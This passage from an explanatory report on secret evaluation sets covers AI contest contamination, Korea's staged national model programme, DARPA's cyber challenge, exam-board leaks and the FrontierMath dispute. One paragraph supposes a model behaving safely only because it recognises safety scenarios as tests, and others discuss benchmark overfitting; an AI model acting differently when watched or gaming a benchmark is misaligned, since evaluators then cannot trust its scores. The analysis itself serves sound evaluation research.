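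The best entry in the first round, announced in July 2025, solved 7.5% of the tasks. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of the same general kind, were then around 75%. Contamination may explain some of that gap, but the comparison exaggerates its effect because the tests also differed in other ways. Konwinski's entrants had to use open models on limited hardware with no internet connection, and their tasks came from a different mix of projects. The scoring also penalized a wrong fix more than a skipped task, which encouraged programs to skip most tasks. Measuring the effect of contamination would require running the same program, under the same rules, on matched bugs from before and after its training.

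Konwinski planned to hold a new round every few months so that entrants could adapt to the format. Low scores in a first round are partly due to entrants' unfamiliarity with the rules, and only repeated rounds can separate this effect from the difficulty of the problems.

Collecting tasks after the deadline costs less than commissioning them and protects against leaks better than any promise of secrecy, but it leaves less time to check the tasks. OpenAI found serious faults in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it re-examined, even though engineers had reviewed them before release. An organiser who has to gather and score new bugs within a few months is likely to miss similar faults.

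## National programmes that eliminate teams in stages

The private prizes above can change their rules between rounds with little more than an announcement, but a government that funds a contest also has to answer to parliament, the press and the teams it eliminates. South Korea's government has had to answer to all three since 2025 over its Independent AI Foundation Model project, abbreviated in Korean as Dokpamo.

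### The Korean project and its scoring

In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI. Each had to design and train its own large model instead of adapting a foreign one. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

The main reward is computing power, which the government rents for the teams. Han and Kim (2026) report in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that each team in the third stage will get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, which cost about 40 billion won to rent. An eliminated team keeps its model but loses this support when it needs to train the next one.

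Each evaluation so far has had 100 points, with 40 from benchmarks, 35 from an expert panel and 25 from users. Digital Today describes the scoring used in January, and the ministry changed the details for August.

| Component | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests commissioned by a state agency | 10 | 15 |
| International benchmarks, the same for all teams | 20 | 25 |
| Benchmarks matched to each team's own target model | 10 | None |
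| Panel of ten outside experts | 35 | 35 |
| Professional users, such as heads of AI startups | 25 | 15 |
| Members of the public | None | 10 |

The tests from the state agency, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), are the only part of the contest that resembles a sealed test set. They were never worth more than 15 points.

### What is known about the hidden items

NIA outsourced the writing of the items. In July 2025 it advertised for contractors to build three sets, covering mathematics, knowledge of Korea and the understanding of long texts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Independent AI Models to Undergo Korean Evaluation* (2025). A ministry official promised to make the sets public so that other developers could use them, but gave no date. In January NIA and the country's AI Safety Institute also tested reliability and safety. By August NIA had added Korean language and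 instruction following. Neither NIA nor the ministry appears to have disclosed whether the areas tested twice had new items the second time.

*독파모 수학 시험지 부실 지적…NIA "외부 검증 마쳐"* (이, 2026), published by ZDNet Korea, gives more details from a parliamentary hearing on 15 October 2026. Kim Jang-gyeom, a member of the People Power Party, said that the contractor had built the mathematics set in four months and that only two of its researchers had reviewed the items, comparing the setters' answers with those of AI models instead of solving the problems. This method misses any error that the setter and the models share. Independent human solvers, like those who checked GSM1k, are more likely to catch such errors.

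Kim also said that an outside check of a sample had found problems in about 5% of the items. NIA's president, Kim Hyung-chul, replied that outside experts, including professors at KAIST, and another quality-control body had separately checked every item for NIA.

Faulty mathematics items can't have decided who was eliminated in August, because third and fourth place were 3.2 points apart. If the eight areas of the NIA test counted about equally, mathematics was worth just under two points out of 100, and 5% of that is about a tenth of a point.

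Two of the eight areas concerned safety, so a team with a dangerous model would have lost at most about four points in those areas. The ministry set a minimum standard for independence, but the published criteria include no minimum for safety.

NIA also kept the contractors' names secret, saying that the third evaluation was still to come. But researchers involved in building the mathematics set had already published a paper that named participating companies and included sample items and foreign models' scores. NIA's president said that the researchers who wrote the paper were not necessarily the contractors. If any of those foreign models ran on its developer's servers, that developer has received the items. This matters less than it would in an open contest, because foreign developers can't enter.

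### January 2026: eliminated by a rule

LG AI Research won the first evaluation with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. NC AI had the lowest score and was eliminated. Naver Cloud scored among the top four, but the ministry eliminated it because its model was not independent enough.

The rules allowed open-source components as long as a team reset the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and trained them again. Naver's technical report showed that its video and audio encoders, which convert video and sound into a form the model can process, used unchanged weights from an existing open model. Naver responded that it had an encoder of its own and that the borrowed parts played a minor role. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that this explanation came too late to count and that Naver had not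 asked about the encoders beforehand.

The ministry seems to have been right about the rule, since using frozen weights is hard to describe as training from scratch. But at the same briefing Ryu promised more detailed guidelines, with points based on how much of the training a team did itself. As in Facebook's deepfake contest, the organiser should have made the disputed rule clearer before the deadline.

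The eliminated teams had ten days to object. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that Naver accepted the decision and would not reapply. The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team, so it held an open call for a replacement and chose Motif Technologies, a startup. The other three teams started the second stage without waiting, because their rented processors would have sat idle. The ministry promised Motif the same total time and computing power, and said it could move the evaluation by about a month.

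### August 2026: the leader on the public index finishes last

For the second evaluation, the ministry replaced its mix of international benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of agent tasks, coding, knowledge and science into one score. Motif's model scored 47.4, ten points ahead of the next Korean team, but the ministry announced Motif's elimination on 18 August.

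Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the component scores:

| Component (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
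| Public panel (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| **Total (100)** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |
| Total without both user panels (75) | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 |

Without the user ratings, Motif would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated. Motif would still have been eliminated if the ministry had dropped only one of the two user panels. Without the public panel, it would have finished 1.3 points behind LG, so the vice minister was right that the public's ratings did not determine the outcome. Without the professional users, it would have been last by 0.3 points.

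The hidden NIA tests had little effect on the result. All four teams scored between 85% and 89% of the 15 available points, and only 0.7 points separated first from last. The public panel was worth only 10 points but had more influence, because its scores were spread over 1.9 points. Secrecy may have prevented contamination of the NIA tests, but they were too easy, or too similar in difficulty for all four models, to rank the teams.

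### Were the user ratings fair?

Both panels rated the models from 1 to 5. Motif averaged 2.8 among the 49 professionals and 2.9 among the 185 members of the public, while LG averaged 3.8 in both groups. If individual ratings vary by about one point, chance would typically shift the professionals' average by 0.14 and the public's by 0.07, which is too little to explain a gap of about one point in both panels.

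The users' ratings could still reflect something other than the model. Motif argued that people who know which company made a model may favour household names. The ministry checked the panels for conflicts of interest, but *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* (Park, 2026) reports that critics asked it to disclose nine things, including whether users could see the developers' names. The panels also used a website built by each team, so a poorly designed website could have lowered a good model's ratings. The ministry said it had asked users to judge the models' content, not the sites' design.

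Motif needed an average about 0.64 higher in both panels to catch up with LG. Brand names and websites would have to explain two thirds of the gap between the two teams. That seems like a lot, but the ministry could easily have settled the question by showing all four models through one plain interface and hiding their names, as First Proof did.

### The weights and the expert panel

Critics complained that a 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to four points in the ministry's scoring. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends this as a sensible correction for an index whose score differences are hard to interpret. But the ministry only multiplied each score by 0.25, as it had to if 100 on the index was worth 25 points.

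A different conversion could have changed which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the index leader all 25 points and scaled the other teams in proportion, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG with 77.6. If it had scaled every component this way, Motif would have been last again, by 0.6 points. The ministry may have used similar scaling in January, because LG's perfect 25 from 49 users is hard to explain as a plain average. Organisers should publish the conversion formula along with the weights.

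The professor's stronger argument is that if the national model were chosen by this index alone, which tests models only in English, every team would spend public money on climbing a private American company's leaderboard. There were already signs of this. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data for improving benchmark results, described itself as the "sole data partner" for Motif's model (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*, iNews24). It advertised the model's results on several benchmarks, including two from the index. Motif's chief executive said the data was used to improve the model's general ability to carry out tasks.

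At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis looked for signs of memorisation or overfitting and found none. The check was limited because Artificial Analysis could see the model's answers but not its training data. Even if Motif did nothing improper, it may have gained from training on the same kinds of task as those in the index, and new test questions would not have removed that advantage.

The expert panel drew the opposite complaint, because LG ranked first with the experts despite coming last on the index. The ten experts read documents and questioned the teams over about five days, and the ministry averaged their scores after removing the highest and lowest. But 15 of the 35 points were for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute, which have little to do with how well the model works. *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) quotes an expert who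 suspected that the conflict-of-interest rules had excluded those who understood the technology best. The three surviving teams scored within 0.4 points of each other, so the panel mainly separated Motif from the rest.

The ministry's explanation for eliminating Motif shifted slightly. On the day of the announcement, it praised the company's technology and pointed to low scores for usability. Two days later, it said Motif had been weak in both the expert and the user evaluations. Both statements fit the scores, but Motif trailed LG by more among users (4.8 points) than among experts (2.4 points).

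### Planted flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A government can avoid some of these disputes by choosing a task that software can score. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. For the hidden test, the organisers planted new flaws in real open-source software, such as the Linux kernel and the database program SQLite. A system could prove it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered it. A repair counted if that input no longer triggered the flaw and the software still worked properly.

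About 40 teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. Together they found 22 planted flaws, or 37% of the total, and repaired 15. The top seven teams received $2 million each and went on to the final.

DARPA held three unscored practice rounds before the scored final in 2025. These let the finalists find crashes and instructions they had misread, and let the organisers test their own harness. A rehearsal might have prevented First Proof's technical faults in June. Practice rounds require extra test items, because items used in them are no longer secret.

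In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. Team Atlanta won $4 million with about 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. The rise from 37% to 86% is an imperfect measure of progress because the final used new software and flaws, and the teams had a year to adapt to the format. Both percentages are also combined totals, and no single system found as many.

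The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. This is some of the best evidence that the contest measured a useful skill, since the teams can't have tuned their systems to flaws that the organisers didn't know about. The organisers also had to inform the software's maintainers before publishing anything, which is extra work that an ordinary exam doesn't create.

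DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, so outsiders can check the winning code for shortcuts. Attackers can use the tools too, but DARPA judged that defenders would gain more. That judgement is easier to defend for systems that also repair the flaws they find than for a collection of prompts that make a model misbehave.

Some public bodies can't write a new test each time. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition software on visa and police photographs, which it can't publish for privacy reasons. Developers submit compiled programs, which NIST runs on its own machines, and each developer may submit only once every few months. NIST can reuse the photographs because the developers never receive them. In the US government's rounds on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, the organisers also ran entrants' software on material they kept secret.

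### Appeals, explanations and deadlines

Unlike private organisers, who can decline to discuss a result, the Korean ministry had to publish more than it wanted to. On 18 August it released only averages and the gaps between first and last place. It thought that naming the leading team in January had brought that team more recognition than its score deserved and stigmatised the others, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). On 20 August it named the best team in each category, and on 27 August it published every team's component scores after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed.

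The concern for the companies was reasonable, but secrecy did not protect Motif, because Han and Kim had obtained its scores and published them on the first day. The ministry would have done better to agree with the teams before the evaluation on what it would release.

Motif's appeal shows that elimination has high stakes even for a team that no longer wants its place back. The company accepted the result but objected nine days later, although it had ruled out taking part in the third stage (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, Newsway). The ministry promised a decision within 15 days (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

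Appeals about hidden items are harder to handle because a team that thinks an item is faulty needs to see it, but the organiser can't show it to one team and then use it again. If the organiser retires every item after one stage, it can show appellants the whole test at once. NIA could not do this in October because it was still protecting information for the third evaluation. A regulator that blocked a model because of a sealed safety test would also face demands to see the items, and might be unable to publish them even after retiring them. It would need an appeals body that could inspect them in confidence.

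Public programmes also tend to negotiate their rules with the entrants. The ministry adjusts its goals every six months to keep up with the technology. It says it settled the August criteria with the teams and that none objected to the final version, which makes a later complaint about the weights less convincing. But the teams that survive one stage then help to shape the next. 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, reports that the ministry would consult the three remaining teams on the third evaluation, and that they wanted benchmarks to count for less. All three had lost to Motif on the index. Their argument may be sound, but someone without a stake in the result should decide it.

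Political goals can change even faster than the rules. The ministry had hoped for models with 95% of the performance of the world's best, but Motif's model scored 47 points, about 75% of the leading model's 63. On the day the ministry eliminated Motif, the vice minister said there was a consensus to restructure the whole project and could not say whether it would still end with support for two winners, as planned. A staged contest always produces survivors, even if they are far from the goal, and a government may lose interest in them before the last round.

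The timetable also put pressure on test preparation. The contractor had four months to prepare the mathematics set, and every week of delay would have left rented processors unused or shortened a team's training time. A ministry could reduce this pressure by commissioning each stage's test items a full stage ahead. It would then have time to check them and could postpone using a weak set without stopping the contest, though items written that early might be too easy by the time the models are ready.

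## What standardized testing learned about reusing and retiring questions

Exam boards had to choose between reusing questions and replacing them long before AI developers did. Tests such as the SAT and the GRE, the main US exam for graduate school applicants, come in many versions, called forms. Universities need to compare candidates who took different forms on different dates. Boards mostly make this possible by repeating some questions, and that practice has led to many of their worst leaks.

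### How exam boards manage their questions

Large exam boards keep an item bank, a store of questions with a record of how candidates have done on each one. *Was the SAT Leaked?* (Gewertz, 2018) describes how people draft each question, review it, revise it, try it out on students and revise it again. Boards often try out new questions by mixing a few unscored ones into a live exam. Candidates can't tell which questions are unscored, so they make a real effort on them, and the board learns how hard each question is before it counts toward a score.

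Boards also limit how many candidates see each question. This matters most in adaptive tests, where a computer picks each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Without a limit, the program would show its most informative questions to almost everyone. Boards retire a question when too many people have seen it, when someone finds it online, or when candidates start doing much better on it than on questions that used to be equally hard.

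An AI competition can try out its items on open models without sending the items to anyone. This will catch some faulty items, but it gives only a rough idea of how hard the items will be for stronger models.

### Item response theory

The records in an item bank should describe a question in a way that doesn't depend on who happened to answer it. Item response theory does this by giving each candidate an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is then

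P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right half the time. A candidate one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a = 1 and an 88% chance if a = 2.

The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b, so adding one to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So if this year's candidates and questions are both new, a board can't tell from the answers alone whether the candidates are better or the questions are easier. To link the two years, it needs to keep some of the questions or some of the candidates the same.

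*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that the theory's assumptions may not hold for AI models. The simplest versions assume that all the answers depend on one ability, and there are often too few models to estimate each item's difficulty well. The paper's archive has answers from 444 models, but only 11 to 252 for any one dataset. An exam board can try a question on thousands of students. A small competition may do better to simply count how many entrants solved each item.

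### Separating better candidates from an easier form

Suppose a board sets a 100-question form each year and repeats 20 of last year's questions. These are the anchor items. The average score rises from 60% to 68%:

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor items | 60% | 63% | +3 |
| 80 other items | 60% | 69.25% | +9.25 |
| Whole form | 60% | 68% | +8 |

The anchor items are the same in both years, so the three-point rise on them is the best estimate of how much the candidates improved. The other five points come from an easier form, so the board would treat an average of 68 this year as equal to 63 on last year's form. In practice, it would use item response theory or a similar method to work out a separate adjustment for each score, because an easier form helps average candidates more than those near the top or bottom.

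The estimate depends on which questions serve as anchors, even if thousands of people answer them. If the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the three-point rise has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, publishes an allowance for this uncertainty, called link error.

A leak does more harm if it includes the anchors. Suppose some candidates had seen the anchors, and the average on them rose to 68% instead of 63%. The whole-form average would be 69%, and the board would conclude that candidates had improved by eight points and the form was only one point easier. Adjusted scores would be about four points too high for everyone, including honest candidates. In an AI competition, contaminated anchors would make the whole field seem to improve faster than it had.

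An organiser that retires every item avoids this error but has no anchors. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise: the organiser retires a fixed fraction of the items each round and adjusts scores between rounds. If it retired the oldest quarter each time, every item would last four rounds and three quarters of the test could serve as anchors. Such anchors are safe only for offline models, since the developer of a hosted model may have kept the items from an earlier round. They could still help detect leaks. If a company's new model improves much more on the old items than on the new ones, and offline models don't, the company has probably seen the old items.

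England uses a separate test to link exam results across years. Its exam boards write new GCSE papers for 16-year-olds every year and later publish them, while a sample of schools also sits the National Reference Test, whose questions stay secret and largely unchanged. Pupils get no individual results from it, so they have little reason to leak the questions. The organiser of an AI competition could likewise reuse a small set of secret questions that never leave its own machines, but could use them only to test models it can run there.

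### Rerunning older models

AI competitions can bring back old models instead of old questions, because a frozen model stays exactly the same between rounds. Exam boards lack this option, since a student who resits an exam a year later has learned and forgotten things in the meantime.

Suppose last year's winner scored 60% and this year's winner scored 70%. The organiser runs last year's winner on the new questions, and it scores 65%. This year's winner is therefore five points better on the new questions, and the other five points of the rise come from easier questions. Recht and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they ran old image classifiers on new ImageNet photographs.

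The comparison is noisy on a small test. If the two winners disagree on 15 of the 100 items, with the new model right on ten and the old one right on five, the five-point gap has a standard error of almost four points. Chaining four such comparisons to cover four years raises the standard error to nearly eight points.

Keeping the same reference models for many rounds would avoid the chain, but a model is a useful reference only while the items are near its level. In item response theory, the information in one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the item. This is 0.25 for a model that solves half the items and about 0.02 for one that solves 2%, so the weaker model would need about 13 times as many items for an equally precise estimate. The best models can improve so quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, that an organiser may have to add new reference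 models every round.

Companies also withdraw hosted models, often within a year or two, and outsiders can't rerun them after that. Even while a model is on sale, the company may change the filters or software around it. Open-weight models are safer references because the organiser can keep a copy, but they are weaker than the best hosted ones.

The organiser has to preserve the harness too. In 1986, reading scores on the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what schoolchildren know, fell implausibly far at two of the three ages tested. Later experiments traced much of the fall to changes in the test booklets and timing. A new harness could similarly shift a reference model's score, as the different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

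New items may affect old and new models differently. For safety tests, adjusting scores for difficulty could even move them in the wrong direction. Suppose the reference models behave safely in 60% of the old scenarios and 50% of the new ones. The organiser concludes that the new scenarios are ten points harder and raises every new model's score to compensate. If a newer model behaved well only because it recognised the scenarios as tests, the adjustment raises a score that was already misleadingly high. The organiser should therefore publish the unadjusted scores as well, and check whether old and new models find roughly the same items difficult.

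### The memorised GRE questions

ETS, the nonprofit that runs the GRE, introduced a computerised adaptive version in November 1993. The paper exam used new questions on each of its four yearly test dates, but the computer version ran almost every day and drew its questions from the same pool. In 1994 the test preparation company Kaplan had employees take it once each and remember as many questions as they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reports that 20 employees collected 70% to 80% of the questions in a few weeks.

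If each person remembers an independent random share x of the pool, 20 people together recover 1 − (1 − x)^20 of it. To recover 75%, each needs to remember only about 7%. If the pool were twice as large and each person remembered the same number of questions, the 20 would recover about half of it, but a team of 41 would get back to 75%. A larger pool makes memorising more work but doesn't stop an organised group.

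ETS's test designers had warned of this a year before the launch, according to court documents cited in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, also says that ETS used a single pool of questions until September 1994 while assuring the New York Senate that it used many at once.

ETS suspended the computer test for a week and arranged for a smaller share of candidates to see each question. It also promised more pools and hundreds more questions, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports. ETS sued Kaplan, and *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise ETS questions again. ETS had found no evidence that the weakness had affected anyone's score.

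In 2002, ETS found evidence that leaked questions were raising GRE scores. Candidates in Asia had been posting remembered questions on Chinese and Korean websites, and The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that average verbal scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. Even if each person who used the websites gained 200 points, about half of all candidates in China must have used them to raise the average that much. Better English teaching probably could not have raised scores so quickly. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only where candidates used the sites.

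ETS returned the GRE to paper in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Korea. In an announcement reproduced in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), ETS said it would retire each paper form after one use. As a result, candidates could take the exam on only two dates in the following year, instead of almost any day.

### Reused SAT forms

The College Board, the nonprofit that owns the SAT, often reused forms of the test abroad after giving them in the United States. Test preparation schools in Asia collected the questions from past test takers, internet forums and sometimes stolen papers. A 2016 Reuters investigation, reprinted in Coconuts as *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before*, found that by June 2013 the College Board knew of leaks from nine of the 18 forms in its worldwide stock. It kept using parts of some of those nine forms in other countries.

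One student told Reuters that a school's booklet had given him the answers to about half of the reading section, on which he got a perfect 800. The overall effect on scores is unknown. A College Board vice president said the organization had no specific statistics on how many candidates had seen questions in advance.

In a letter to Reuters, the College Board (2016) said its response to a leak depends on when it learns of it. If there is time, it replaces the test form. If the test is close and few people seem to have the material, it may go ahead and look for suspicious answers afterwards. If the leak is wider, it cancels. In January 2016 it cancelled the exam in China and Macau because it couldn't deliver another form in time, while the exam in Hong Kong went ahead with a different form. An AI competition organiser can switch files in minutes, but only if it has a spare sealed test set.

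Questions can also leak before they are used in an exam. THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016) reports that the College Board had to withdraw several test forms from its schedule in August 2016 after a breach exposed hundreds of questions for future exams. In November 2026, according to the College Board (2026), intruders using AI tools got into some of its account systems, though it has found no evidence that they reached the test content. A bank that holds years of future questions is an attractive target, and a breach exposes fewer questions if the organiser writes them one round at a time.

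The College Board cut the number of overseas test dates in 2017 but did not promise to stop reusing forms, according to THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017). The following year, a parent sued over claims that an August exam in the United States had repeated a form used in Asia the previous autumn. The SAT is now taken on computers, and its questions vary between students. Yet The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) reports that websites in China are still selling test questions.

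### New contests that leaked in advance

The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) have new questions every year, so nobody can prepare by memorising an old paper. Instead, thieves get the new questions before the contest. Tatler's *Solutions for Sale*, an investigation by the student newspaper of Lakeside School in Seattle, verified that someone had posted the problems and solutions for the November 2025 AMC 12A a full day before the contest. Sellers charged $200 to $400 for a set of solutions. Some said they had registered as contest sites to receive the papers early.

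More than 250 students had perfect scores on the AMC 12A in 2025, compared with fewer than 30 in 2022 and a previous record of 46. The score needed to qualify for the next stage also rose. The organiser invites at least the top 5% on each version, so when some students buy answers, honest students need higher scores to qualify. Tatler puts the rise in the qualifying score at nearly 20 points out of 150, but the table in Pengi's *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds* shows rises of 10.5 and 12 points on the two versions.

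Without anchor items, it is hard to tell how much of that rise came from cheating. The 12A average rose by about eight points, which an easier paper could also explain. The jump in perfect scores is better evidence of cheating, since a slightly easier paper is unlikely to produce more than five times the previous record number.

These leaks also matter for AI tests that use human results to judge how hard a contest was, as *MathArena* did. If cheating raises the human scores, the problems will look easier than they were, and the models' results will look less impressive.

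The organiser, the Mathematical Association of America, says it has disqualified cheats and banned some for life. It has also shortened the time between sending out papers and starting the exam, and told Tatler that it released the 2026 AIME, the next contest in the series, to local managers only 30 minutes before the exam window. But Tatler found one of the two AIME papers online about five hours before the window opened. This kind of theft should be easier to prevent in an AI competition, which doesn't have to send its test to thousands of schools.

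Exams that start at different times in different places give sellers time to pass questions to students who haven't yet taken them. Tatler's *SAT and AP Exam Answers Sold Nationwide* describes how, in May 2026, sellers obtained Advanced Placement questions from the eastern United States and sold them to students further west before their exams began. An AI competition can reduce this risk by running every model in the same short period.

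### What boards publish afterwards

Boards follow three broad policies on old questions:

| Policy | Examples | Link between years | Damage from a leak | Who can find faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write new questions and publish them | AMC, GCSE | Weak without a separate link test | One exam | Anyone, after the exam |
| Keep questions secret and reuse them | Computerised GRE, many SAT forms | Anchor items | Every later use | Mainly the board |
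| Release some and keep the rest | NAEP, PISA | Anchor items among those kept | The trend over time | Anyone, for the released part |

Reusing questions is easier for NAEP and PISA than for an admissions exam because they measure populations, and students gain nothing from a high score. Each student also answers only a fraction of the questions. The organiser of an AI competition could likewise send each company only part of the test. Comparisons between companies would then be less precise, and the organiser would need item response theory or shared items to put their scores on one scale. Keeping some items for later rounds would still be risky, because AI developers have much more to gain from a good result than a student in a PISA sample does.

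A 1979 New York law let people who took admissions tests ask for the questions, the correct answers and their own answers. Testing companies warned that they would have to write many more questions, charge more and offer fewer test dates. Supporters replied that writing questions accounted for only a small part of the fee, and that people should be able to check an exam that affected their future. The Association of American Medical Colleges sued on copyright grounds and in 1980 won a court order that protected its exam from disclosure.

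Disclosure soon led to a correction. In 1981 a student in Florida showed that the official answer to a geometry question on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, was wrong, and the testing company raised about 240,000 scores.

Whether test makers can afford to use each form only once is still disputed, and the answer depends a great deal on how many people share the cost. The College Board told Reuters in 2016 that doing this for the SAT could more than double the fee, then up to $54.50. People familiar with the process put the cost of a form at about $1 million. At that price, six extra forms a year would cost about $94 for each of the 64,000 students who took the SAT in East Asia in 2013–14, but less than 1% of the College Board's annual revenue of $841 million. The board might need more than six, since it uses different forms in different regions and keeps backups.

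The computerised GRE's questions were harder to disclose, because releasing one candidate's questions exposes part of a pool that other candidates will still face. The Dartmouth's *New computerized test may be tougher* (1993) reported that the version launched that year did not let candidates see their scored tests. FairTest says New York extended some of its disclosure rules to adaptive exams in 1996. ETS's *GRE Bulletin* for 2018–19 still listed a question-and-answer review service for New York candidates only.

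Boards can also choose who sees the questions they plan to publish. Before the redesigned SAT's first US date in March 2016, the College Board identified people who seemed to have registered for reasons other than applying to college. It moved them to the May test, whose form it already planned to disclose. AIMO did something similar when it tested o3-preview on problems it no longer needed. An AI organiser could do the same with every hosted model by testing it last, on items about to be retired.

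### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

Kaplan needed 20 people to reconstruct three quarters of a question pool, while the developer of a hosted model can log a whole test in one run. Limits on how often each question is shown rely on candidates seeing a few questions each and forgetting most of them, so they give little protection against such a developer.

A student who has memorised an exam may tell a few friends, but has no further use for the questions after starting university. A developer can train a model on the questions, make any number of copies of that model and use the same data for every later one. The developer can also run a model thousands of times on a logged test to find out which changes improve the score, while a student can sit the SAT only a few times a year.

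Leaks are also harder to notice in AI competitions. ETS could recognise the 100-point rise in China as suspicious because the average ability of a country's students changes slowly. AI models often improve by a comparable amount between releases without any cheating.

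## How organisers can prove that a secret test was fair

A developer can gain a lot by seeing a secret test early, and outsiders may never find out. Outsiders also can't tell whether the questions were sound, whether the organiser changed them after seeing the scores, or whether the model tested is the one on sale. A dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, raised several of these doubts.

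### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the set. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

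Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor.

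Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports, citing the forum post that started the dispute, that most had expected only Epoch to use their work. Epoch's contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

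OpenAI said it had not used the FrontierMath problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. In a reply quoted on the page of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on them. A promise not to train on a test doesn't cover other ways a company can benefit from it, such as choosing the version of a model that scores best.

Epoch's holdout set, which it presented as its independent check, has only 50 problems and can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complained that an Epoch official had suggested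 the holdout already existed when the team was still working on it. He also objected that OpenAI would own and see the problem statements. Seeing the statements matters because OpenAI could easily afford to pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems.

People outside OpenAI, including the organiser, Epoch, also had trouble interpreting the scores. OpenAI reported 32% for its smaller o3-mini model, while Epoch measured 11%. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing time or a different selection of problems. It added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

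Epoch is now more open about the conflict of interest, but hasn't removed it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI provided funding and has "exclusive access to a subset" of the problems. Epoch has a better rule for a newer collection of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page on them, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions and promises to grant that access uniformly and never exclusively.

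### Separating the people involved

One company sponsored FrontierMath, owned its items and was also an entrant. Cruz and Aji propose dividing a contest's organisers into four groups: a steering committee to set the rules, a task committee to select and seal the items, operators to run the harness, and a separate team to write the report. Entrants could appeal against scoring faults. Wohnig and colleagues want a board with rotating members from several institutions to publish a summary of each test's topics and difficulty while the items are still secret.

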